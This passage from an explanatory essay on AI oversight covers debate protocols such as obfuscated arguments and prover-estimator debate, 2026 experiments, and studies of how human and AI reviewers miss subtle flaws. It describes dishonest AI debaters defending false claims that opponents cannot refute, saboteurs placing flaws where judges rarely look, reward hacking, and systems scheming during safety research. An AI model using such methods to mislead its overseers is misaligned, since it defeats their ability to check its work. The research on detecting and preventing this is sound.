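Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a published product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one to attack could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice. Factoring is famously hard, so the judge wouldn't expect anyone to find the mistake, and the failure to find it is no evidence for the argument.

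The main difficulty is that an honest argument can look the same as an obfuscated one. Suppose an honest debater gives a correct argument with 1,000 steps, and the opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't find it. An honest opponent would say exactly the same thing about an obfuscated argument. If judges side with the critic in such cases, they will reject long correct arguments, but if they side with the person making the argument, they will accept false ones. Asking the critic to locate the mistake, which worked well with the hospital plan, no longer helps.

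Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. For comparison, they also wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

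This evidence is suggestive but limited. The team worked with a few tricky questions and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The logical construction is sound regardless of what happened in the physics debates, but it shows only that obfuscated arguments exist, not how often a system would find them in training or how often a capable opponent would be unable to answer them.

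Even a knowledgeable opponent can get stuck, because experts often know things for reasons they can't spell out to a layperson. A database engineer who has seen dozens of hospital systems move to new software might be rightly sure that a plan will fail without being able to name the two parts that clash. Barnes and Christiano think that people can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend with an argument that a layperson can check step by step. The same problem affects iterated amplification, where the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer.

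Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust a large argument if it is still small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if it is robust enough to be wrong only when it contains many flaws. Suppose a judge checks 20 random steps of a 1,000-step argument. If a single bad step ruins the argument, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are bad, the judge has at least an 88% chance of finding one of them. Later work on debate builds on this difference.

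### Estimating instead of locating

The simplest way around obfuscation is to make debaters write everything down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest system can always win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest system with vastly more. But the debaters have to produce the full argument in a form people can judge. For software, this would mean documentation that explains how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to write, even when the AI system's own computation is short.

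In 2025 the same three researchers tried a different approach in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The critic no longer has to find the error. The system defending an answer is the prover, and its opponent, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. A debate runs like this:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is right.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims whose truth would settle it.
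3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including to the different combinations of true and false answers.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too low or too high.
5. They divide that subclaim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge the one that remains.

In the last round, the prover's reward is

s × (outcome − estimate)

where the outcome is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if false, and s is +1 if the prover said the estimate was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use a similar formula, but the estimator's new probabilities supply the outcome, so he pays for contradicting himself. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with her answer.

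Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. In ordinary debate, the opponent has to pick the false subclaim and has a 10% chance of doing so. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can instead give each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and reject the main claim because exactly one subclaim is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and challenges the 90% as too low. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. It does no better by challenging the 90% as too high. To gain on average, the prover would need information about the subclaims that the estimator lacks.

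The example also shows why the estimator needs to give probabilities for combinations of steps. In the chain of 100 steps, each was 99% likely to be right and the conclusion was 37% likely to follow, but only because the steps were independent. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, each is still 99% likely to be right, but the conclusion cannot follow. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, the chance that the conclusion follows is 99%.

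The main theorem has two halves. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose way of dividing the question is stable, can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever the estimator does. Here d is the number of times they divide a claim, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to mistakes in its parts. Against any prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold her average reward to at most

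(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover who is right on 70% of questions therefore gets at most about 70% of the honest reward, and does best by answering correctly. This half of the theorem doesn't require stability, so an obfuscated argument can't win on average.

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion must change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, however the changes are related to one another. Suppose the question is whether most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If a random quarter of them were wrong, each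 favourable study would have a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would always change, so ρ is 4.

The hospital plan does badly by this standard. If the case for it is that all 66 pairs of parts are compatible, a single incompatible pair defeats that case. If that pair is picked at random, each answer has only a 1/66 chance of changing, but the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 66. Developers could set ρ that high in the rules, but the number of debates needed for a useful training signal would then grow as fast as the number of checks. With a low ρ, an honest prover may lose even when the plan is safe. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors consider this the right way for their method to fail, because it can't tell true arguments of this kind from false ones.

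A prover might make a more stable argument for the same plan by restoring 50 old backups into a copy of the new software and comparing the prescriptions before and after. If the codes clashed, nearly all of these tests would fail, so the conclusion wouldn't depend on a judge getting any one of them right. The paper recommends something similar for software, where the prover can supply many tests and the estimator can be unsure about each one. But this redundancy only helps with problems that somebody thought to test for.

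Brown-Cohen and his co-authors hope that questions fall into two groups. Lean could check precise arguments such as mathematical proofs, while prover-estimator debate would handle arguments from noisy evidence. The hospital plan doesn't fit well in either group. Like a proof, it depends on exact details, but people have to judge them in ordinary language.

The theorem has other limits. Its bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each step. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for 12, so the prover has to divide claims into a few pieces at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, not for each one. Three researchers found and fixed an error in the definition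 of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem, and later joined as co-authors.

### Replies and tests from 2026

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen removed some of these limits. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let the critic either pick a subclaim to examine by a prescribed random method or show that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, in which case the system defending it loses. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on a subject support her claim, and that a majority would be enough to establish it. If there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong or irrelevant. Bob, the critic, has about a 1 in 4 chance of hitting one of them each time he picks a paper at random, so ten picks give him a 94% chance of catching her. If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single bad one could overturn the majority.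 Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules let him object that the argument is too sensitive.

The new guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both systems whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it can ask people for verdicts but assumes nothing about how they reach them. In the worst case, the number of subclaims a debate must examine grows with ρ^d. When a conclusion needs every part to be right and nobody can locate the error, this means checking essentially everything.

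Li and colleagues call their restriction natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that combines fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is slightly wrong. That is a good rule for weighing scientific papers, but it suits engineering less well, where a sound design can depend on many details all being right. Rejecting every such design would mean losing many good ones. But their limit doesn't apply if the critic can see the error. A capable AI reviewer could probably spot the clash between parts 4 and 9, and then ordinary debate would be enough.

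Training systems to behave as the theory requires may be difficult. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes itself as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with language models. Guan and Hou started with a one-billion-parameter model and used questions about long reading passages, with larger commercial models standing in for the human judge. They trained for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round. They found that the systems consistently failed to learn truthful reasoning, and instead exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour.

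Guan and Hou argue that scale isn't the only problem, because the incentives in the theory don't reliably hold when a model is trained by small adjustments. Their experiment is weak evidence for that claim. In an untrained baseline, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, which suggests that the model was barely capable of the task. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's answers on subclaims, which is simpler than the game in the theorem. The result does show that a developer can't expect honesty just from copying the rules into a training program.

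Ordinary debate has done better in recent tests with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an experiment in which language models learned mathematics from an AI judge's verdicts. When the researchers trained a single model directly, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. The researchers could measure accuracy because the mathematics problems had known answers, so the study doesn't show whether debate helps with work that nobody can check.

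Whether debate helps also depends on the judge's ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer without an opponent. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate did better only when the weaker model acting as judge was above a certain level of ability. Irving and colleagues had expected such a threshold but didn't know whether people would be above it. These experiments can't settle that, because the judges were models.

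### Contested parts and shared assumptions

Even after a perfect debate, a person must answer a final question, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people always can. They consider AI systems that do safety research on their successors. The researchers have to decide whether a new system is scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden goal. One part of that question might be how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new system. Experts could disagree about this for the same reasons they disagree about the main question, yet existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research.

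They also object that verdicts on the parts may not be independent, as with the five safety studies that all depended on one assumption. In their example, an AI system writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

Looking for papers that share an assumption won't reveal every such connection. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are. Suppose you toss two coins and write down whether the first landed heads, whether the second did, and whether they matched. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. A judge who compared all 45 pairs among ten papers could miss a relationship like this, just as comparing pairs of parts would miss the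 role of the deleted table in the hospital plan.

Debate has some ways to deal with related evidence. Barnes and Christiano let debaters make one estimate depend on another, so an honest debater can say that claim A is 50% likely to be true and that claim B is certainly false if A is true. Prover-estimator debate asks for probabilities of whole combinations, and stability limits the damage from relationships that nobody has noticed. If ρ is 4 and each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, however closely the errors are connected, whereas a judge who assumed the errors were independent would have put that chance close to zero.

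But this protection works only once everyone has agreed on a rule for combining the parts, such as going with the majority of studies. When the parts are ten papers about a new AI system, people disagree about how to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods don't solve this problem satisfactorily. A few of the most important papers would be easier to combine, but the judge would then have to trust whoever chose them.

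One proposal is to test AI systems on sets of related events with known outcomes, to see whether the systems combine the evidence correctly. Another is to have an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score these by how well a separate system could use them to predict the original research's conclusions. People would have much less to read, but if the original papers all shared a false assumption, the condensed studies could score well by repeating it.

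## What makes a flaw subtle, and how often reviewers find it

Whether an important flaw is subtle depends on who is looking, for how long and by what method. Someone could read ten papers closely and never question an assumption that all ten share, while a specialist who rejects that assumption would object on the first page.

The clash between parts 4 and 9 of the hospital plan is subtle for a contractor who reads the plan for twenty minutes, but an engineer who restores an old backup into a copy of the new software can easily see it, because the wrong drugs appear on the screen.

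A new way of checking can expose errors that have survived decades of reading. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using an AI model to predict boiling points, and its predictions kept disagreeing with a widely used reference database. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that he assumed the model was wrong until he went back to the original papers and found that the errors were in the database. Some came from measurements in century-old studies. A chemist who looks up a single value has nothing to compare it with, so a wrong value looks the same as a correct one.

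Subtle flaws are often small on the page, but they can still be serious. A misplaced decimal point can multiply a dose by ten. A misspelt heading, by contrast, is minor even if nobody notices it, because correcting it barely improves the plan. Subtle flaws can also be large. If the hospital plan has no procedure for going back to the old software, a whole chapter is missing, but a judge who checks only what is written may not notice.

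A subtle flaw doesn't have to be deliberate. The clash in the hospital plan is equally hard to find whether it came from carelessness or sabotage. But a saboteur can put a flaw where the judge is least likely to look, so a detection rate measured on accidental errors may overstate how often judges catch deliberate ones.

### Common kinds of subtle flaw

For *FindTheFlaws* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues collected long answers to difficult questions, some correct and some flawed, and had experts check them and mark the errors. A longer version of the paper (2025) prints several of the answers with the experts' comments.

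GPT-4's answer to one medical question has a serious omission. The question describes a woman on long-term treatment to prevent another blood clot after one spread to her lungs. It gives her latest blood tests and asks which clotting factor comes first in the pathway that the treatment targets. GPT-4 described the main types of blood thinner and chose factor X, but never mentioned the test results. A clinician pointed out that one of her clotting times was raised and another was normal, which indicates a pathway that starts with factor VII. A judge could check what GPT-4 wrote about each drug and still miss the omission.

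Other flaws are conflicts between parts of the work. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI system that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and says to confirm the order anyway. The system should check the cart for dairy before placing the order. A polite confirmation looks fine to a judge who reads only the last message.

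A flaw can also be subtle because it appears only in rare cases. One program in *FindTheFlaws* is supposed to print the heights of the three tallest mountains on a list of ten. It sorts the heights correctly but skips any height that equals the one before it, so if two of the top three mountains are equally tall, it prints only two numbers. A judge who tests it only on lists with ten different heights will see the right answer every time.

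A false premise can spoil an argument whose other steps are all correct. One question defines an operation on fractions, a ∗ b = a + b + 3, and asks whether the fractions form a group under it. One rule for a group is that (a ∗ b) ∗ c must equal a ∗ (b ∗ c). The flawed solution works out the left side as a + b + c + 6, compares it with a + (b ∗ c), which is a + b + c + 3, and concludes that the rule fails. The arithmetic is right, but the solution uses an ordinary plus sign where the rule has ∗. With the correct symbol, both sides are equal and the fractions do form a group.

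Finally, the evidence may be fabricated or selective. Maxim Topaz of the Columbia School of Nursing was using an AI app to polish a paper when the app inserted a reference to a nonexistent study. The reference got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. Topaz and his colleagues then audited 2.5 million biomedical papers (a figure from The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*) and found more than 4,000 invented references in almost 3,000 of them. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* says the invented references were on topic and correctly formatted, with real researchers' names and plausible dates.

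Anyone can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but reviewers don't routinely do this. Selective evidence is harder to catch because every source is real. If 20 trials have tested a drug and a summary cites only the 8 that found a benefit, a reviewer can look up all 8 references without finding anything wrong.

### Inspecting, recognising and reporting

For a flaw to affect a verdict, the judge has to look at the relevant part of the work, realise that something is wrong with it, and say so. The chance of all three is

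detection rate = P(inspects) × P(recognises, having inspected) × P(reports, having recognised)

As a hypothetical example, if a judge looks in the right place half the time, recognises half of the flaws they look at, and reports 80% of those they recognise, the detection rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. The judge misses four out of five flaws despite doing reasonably well at every stage.

More time mostly helps judges inspect more of the work, while more expertise mostly helps them recognise flaws. To find a conflict between two parts, a judge has to inspect them together. A contractor who compares four random pairs of parts in the hospital plan would have only a 6% chance of detecting the clash, even if they were certain to recognise and report it once they compared the right pair.

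The mountain program shows how someone can inspect a flawed line without recognizing the bug. In an argument defending the program, GPT-4 called the check for equal heights unnecessary, then concluded that it "does not affect the correctness of the solution". A judge who read this argument might be less likely to find the bug than one who read only the code, because GPT-4 pointed to the right line and then dismissed it.

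Reporting can also fail after the judge has recognised the problem. The coffee company used an AI judge to monitor its ordering system, and Zhang and colleagues examined 220 of its reviews. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of them, but none of the 220 conversations failed the quality check. The verdict depended only on whether the system had crashed or broken a fixed rule, not on the notes. The scoring form also had categories for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, but none for mistakes with the cart or order confirmation. The judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about such mistakes under brand voice.

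This was one company's product, and the judge was a model, so the numbers are weak evidence about people. But human judges can face the same obstacle. A contractor who ranks two plans might notice the clash in one and still prefer it overall, and the ranking alone can't show that they noticed it.

Adding reviewers should help if they find flaws independently of one another. If each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so together they would find 67% of flaws. Ten reviewers would find 89%.

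But the same 20% could also arise if half of the flaws were invisible to everyone, perhaps because no reviewer had the necessary knowledge, and each reviewer found 40% of the rest. Five reviewers would then find only 46% of all flaws, ten would find just under 50%, and no number of reviewers could find more than half. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that what a panel finds depends on whether its reviewers miss the same flaws, as well as on their average detection rate.

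### How experts did on AI-written answers

For their medical dataset, Recchia and colleagues chose exam questions so that GPT-4's answer disagreed with the official one 80% of the time. Clinicians then evaluated GPT-4's explanations without seeing the official answers, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. For the programming dataset, the researchers had GPT-4 insert bugs into working programs. They kept only bugs that made a program fail its tests, then chose 325 that GPT-4 failed to detect.

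For science, the researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 drafted arguments for wrong answers. Twenty specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, checked the drafts and were told to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet and use a calculator. They changed 165 of the 198 drafts. For mathematics and related subjects, the researchers had GPT-4 corrupt correct solutions, then reviewed every altered solution by hand.

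The remaining dataset covers law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. At least two experts independently checked every sentence of the AI-written arguments. Other experts later repeated some of these checks to measure human performance. The table shows their false acceptance rate (the share of flawed items they accepted as correct) and the share of flaws that people and the best AI model named correctly.

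| Material | False acceptance rate, human experts | Flaws named correctly, human experts | Flaws named correctly, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 56% | 34% | 80% |
| Sentences about law | 18% | 59% | 82% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 13% | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 10% | 85% | 82% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 8% | 60% | 77% |
| Programs | 2% | not measured | not measured |

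The human figures for surgery come from a majority vote of three clinicians, and the other human figures come from one expert per item. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

The results for programs show that how subtle a flaw is depends heavily on who checks for it and how. Human programmers missed about 2% of the bugs, though GPT-4 had missed all of them. The programmers also had a good way of checking. They had to supply an input on which the program failed to call it wrong, or four on which it worked to call it right.

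The clinicians did far worse, accepting more than half of the flawed answers. They correctly accepted 92% of the sound ones, so they were probably too trusting. But the researchers had chosen questions that were hard for GPT-4, and the official answers may not always have been right. Recchia and colleagues left 97 of the 319 cases out of the analysis because neither of the two clinicians who first reviewed the question had chosen the official answer. Most of the clinicians had trained in Britain and the exam was American, which may explain some of the disagreement with the official answers.

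After 149 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only about 20% of this set right. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' agreement rates hardly changed. A warning that flaws are common may help some judges, but contractors rating AI answers usually don't know how many are wrong.

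A judge can also have a low false acceptance rate because they reject too much. A judge who rejected everything would have a rate of zero but would be useless. On the science questions, OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 96% of the flawed solutions but also 45% of the correct ones, according to Recchia and colleagues.

A judge can correctly reject an answer without finding what is wrong with it. A judge who rejects work for the wrong reason may well accept the next piece with the same flaw. GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini at telling flawed science solutions from correct ones, but it identified the first error in only 41% of the flawed ones, while o3-mini did so in 62%. Another AI model decided whether each description of the error matched the expert's, so small differences in these figures mean little.

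Errors are hardest to find when the conclusion is right. In one study, researchers picked out arguments that correctly said whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these, and a human programmer in 26%. Two programmers had originally reviewed each argument, and in most cases only one of them found anything wrong, so the two may have disagreed about what counts as a fault. They agreed 97% of the time, however, on whether the program worked.

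The sentence-by-sentence reviews allow a rough estimate of how many flaws even careful experts miss. Of 2,383 sentences about surgery, both doctors objected to 598 and only one objected to another 479. If every objection was justified and each doctor had the same independent chance of catching each flaw, that chance would be about 71%, and both doctors would have missed about 96 further flaws. Some of the lone objections were probably mistaken, which would make this estimate too high. But the estimate leaves out any flaws that neither doctor was able to see, so the true number could be much higher.

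### Errors planted in medical papers

Scientific peer review provides larger samples of human judges. In a planted-error study, researchers insert known errors into a paper and count how many the reviewers report. Schroter and colleagues published one with 607 reviewers in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* in 2008. They took three randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and removed details that would identify the authors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that they then added nine major errors to each.

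Each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers. On average they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%), according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, a paper on automated checks of trial reports, gives a similar average for what appears to be the same nine-error study, and adds that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none.

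Reviewers differed from one another by more than chance would explain. If everyone had the same 29% chance of reporting each error, independently of the others, the number of errors each reviewer found would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. The actual standard deviation was 1.9 for the paper with the lowest average. Some reviewers must have been considerably more thorough or knowledgeable than others, so choosing reviewers well could matter as much as adding more of them. The averages don't show whether almost everyone missed certain errors, which an editor would need to know to predict how many errors a panel would find.

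Lack of time probably doesn't explain all of this. In a trial of training for reviewers at the *British Medical Journal*, untrained reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on a paper, more than five times as long as the contractor has for the hospital plan. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training them through workshops, mentoring and feedback made no difference to the quality of their reports. The trials' results conflicted, and many participants may have dropped out, so a modest benefit is still possible.

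The detection rate probably understates what the reviewers could see. A journal asks reviewers to help decide whether to publish a paper, and a single fatal error is enough to reject it. A reviewer who found that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments improperly could reasonably stop there, without reporting or even looking for the other eight errors. That reviewer would reach the right verdict but have a low error count. The missing errors matter less for deciding whether to accept the paper than for learning from the list of faults, because an author who fixes the one reported error may resubmit the paper with the other eight.

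### Language models on the same papers

In 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the papers from the 2008 study to 15 language models. They described the results in *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. The Polish technology site Geekweek reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, while the human reviewers found 27%. The weakest model found more than half. The human figure is slightly lower than the averages above, perhaps because the two sources count errors differently.

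If a model can find 96% of the errors by reading the papers, missing information can't be the main reason people overlooked them. Reviewers must have failed to inspect the right passage, failed to recognise the problem, or decided not to report it.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. The preprint acknowledges that nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error and that many may have stopped after finding a fatal one. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair because a model doesn't stop looking. The models could also draw on modern guidelines for clinical trials, some of which were not yet in general use in 2008. A fairer test would be to ask today's reviewers to list every error they can find in the same papers.

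Rust's team did address another objection, that the models might have memorised the old papers. They planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of which appeared after the models had finished training, and gave the models no internet access. The best detection rate rose to 99%.

The models also reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases where the team had planted nothing. Some of these flaws may have been real. The most common complaint was that a paper's conclusions went beyond its results, and some of the papers they flagged were in leading medical journals. But false alarms could take up a lot of a judge's time. Suppose ten of 100 passages contain an error, and a model flags 96% of those and 20% of the sound ones. A judge would have to check about 28 flagged passages, 18 of which would be sound.

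Highly rated reviews don't necessarily find more errors. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which former journal editors preferred AI reviews to human ones in 87% of comparisons. But the editors had no list of known errors to check the reviews against.

Clinical trials are also unusually easy to check because they follow strict procedures, so a reader can check the paper against a list of requirements. Nobody has such a list for hospital software plans, and even if one existed, a conflict between two individually sensible parts would not violate any single item on it.

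### Flaws that nobody planted

Researchers who plant errors have a complete list of them, so they can easily calculate a detection rate. But they also decide how obvious the errors are, and may choose ones that are simpler to describe or more self-contained than real errors. Studies of real errors avoid this problem, but they can include only the flaws that somebody eventually found, so the total number is uncertain.

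The available detection rates for real flaws are also low. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. A reporting deficiency means that a paper leaves out something it should have reported, so the low rate fits the idea that omissions are especially hard to notice. But not all of these omissions would have changed a trial's conclusions, and reviewers may have ignored some as unimportant.

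Language models have also done much worse on real errors, at least until recently. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found about 21% of them. Some of the gap between this and the 96% for planted errors may come from the models rather than the errors, because the systems tested on these papers were from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. We would need to run the newest models on the same 83 papers to know how much of the gap comes from the errors.

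A collection of published mistakes like this one can't show how often human reviewers find errors, because it leaves out every paper whose errors reviewers caught before publication.

Another approach is to count the errors that remain in papers after review. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do this for published AI research. Qazinform reports that a Stanford-led study of papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found an average of 3.8 objective errors per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. These are mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures, which a reader can verify without judging the paper's importance. The AI tool that counted them can raise false alarms, and many of the errors may have been minor. Even so, reviewers seem to leave several checkable mistakes in a typical NeurIPS paper.

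Repeating a paper's experiments exposes problems that reading it can't. According to Qazinform, researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents rerun experiments from papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had chosen for talks in 2026. The agents found at least five testable claims in each of 92 papers, but reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of them. Not every failure means the paper is wrong, since an agent may lack the right data or computing power, or run the experiment badly. But the failures do show how much of a paper reviewers normally have to take on trust.

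### Errors in tests that experts built

Tests for AI systems contain errors in their answer keys, even though the people who write them choose the questions themselves and can have other experts check them. These writers also have strong reasons to get the answers right, since every model that answers a question correctly loses marks if the key is wrong.

Researchers have widely used GPQA Diamond, a high-quality subset of a larger set of science questions, to compare leading models. Recchia and colleagues cite an estimate that between 74% and 100% of its official answers are correct. They suspect that 74% is too low because OpenAI's o3 reportedly matched the official answers 87.7% of the time. If more than 12.3% of those answers were wrong, o3 must have given some of the same wrong answers as the people who wrote the test. A model can share an expert's misconception, but this is unlikely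 to happen often.

The team marked seven of the 198 questions (about 3.5%) as unreliable because its own specialists seriously disagreed with the question writers. That count includes only the problems found by one more round of checking.

The evidence for TheoremQA, a test covering mathematics, physics, engineering, computer science and finance, is weaker. Its creators had a validator answer 20 randomly chosen questions, and 19 of the answers matched the official ones. With a sample that small, one disagreement is compatible with an error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. Recchia and colleagues kept only 95 of the 187 questions that had detailed solutions, partly because of mistakes in the original material. They also dropped questions whose solutions were too brief to verify or in which GPT-4 had failed to insert a suitable error.

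Selecting hard questions, as was done with the medical exam, can concentrate the mistakes in a test. Suppose 5% of the official answers in a large exam are wrong, and a model answers 95% of the questions correctly, including every question whose official answer is wrong. The model will be marked wrong on the 5% it missed and on the 5% with wrong official answers. If a researcher keeps only those questions, half of their official answers will be wrong. The real proportions in the medical exam are unknown, and GPT-4 certainly made many mistakes of its own, but this is a good reason to have clinicians check the questions again after selecting them.

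More checking helps only if somebody acts on the result. For several of the seven GPQA questions that the later specialists rejected, one of the original validators had already reported doubt about the answer, but the question stayed in the test.

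## Why a judge who checks can still be convinced, and what help changes

The clinicians who accepted more than half of GPT-4's flawed medical answers had typically spent half an hour on each question. Even a careful check can fail, because what people already believe about an answer affects what they look for and what they conclude if they find nothing.

### Trust in machines, prior beliefs and rare errors

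Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. A contractor who skips the drug codes in the hospital plan because a computer generated them shows this bias. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An example is a contractor who decides early on that the plan is competent, then spends the remaining time looking up things it gets right. The two often occur together, because people who believe that the AI is usually right can set out to confirm that belief.

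People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too, and drivers are less likely to notice hazards that have become rare.

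*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, become less willing to say that a target is present, and answer "no" faster. Rarity can therefore lower the detection rate both during the search and when people decide whether to report a target.

The effect matters more as AI systems make fewer mistakes. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 answers and misses flaws at the rates Wolfe's team found. If half of the answers are flawed, the judge approves 35 of the 500 bad ones. If 1% are flawed, the judge approves 3 of the 10. There are 50 times fewer flawed answers in the second case, but the number approved falls only about twelvefold, because the judge is four times as likely to miss each one.

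Those rates come from quick visual searches and may be different for someone reading a plan. Still, a contractor who has just approved 200 sound plans has little reason to read the next one slowly. The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. The only attempt that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. Developers could try the same thing by adding plans with known errors to a contractor's queue, but the bursts also produced more false alarms.

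### How research made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people can catch a model's mistakes when they have time and access to the web. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each of them 48 difficult questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. For every question, a participant took three steps:

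1. Estimate how likely each answer is to be right.
2. Read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model is usually but not always right, and revise the estimate.
3. Research the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and give a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. About half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These participants got 73% of the questions right, and the others got 74%. Participants spent roughly 16 hours each on research, but neither group did better than if it had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

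On average, people grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they were picking up some useful information, but not enough to make them less confident in the wrong answers.

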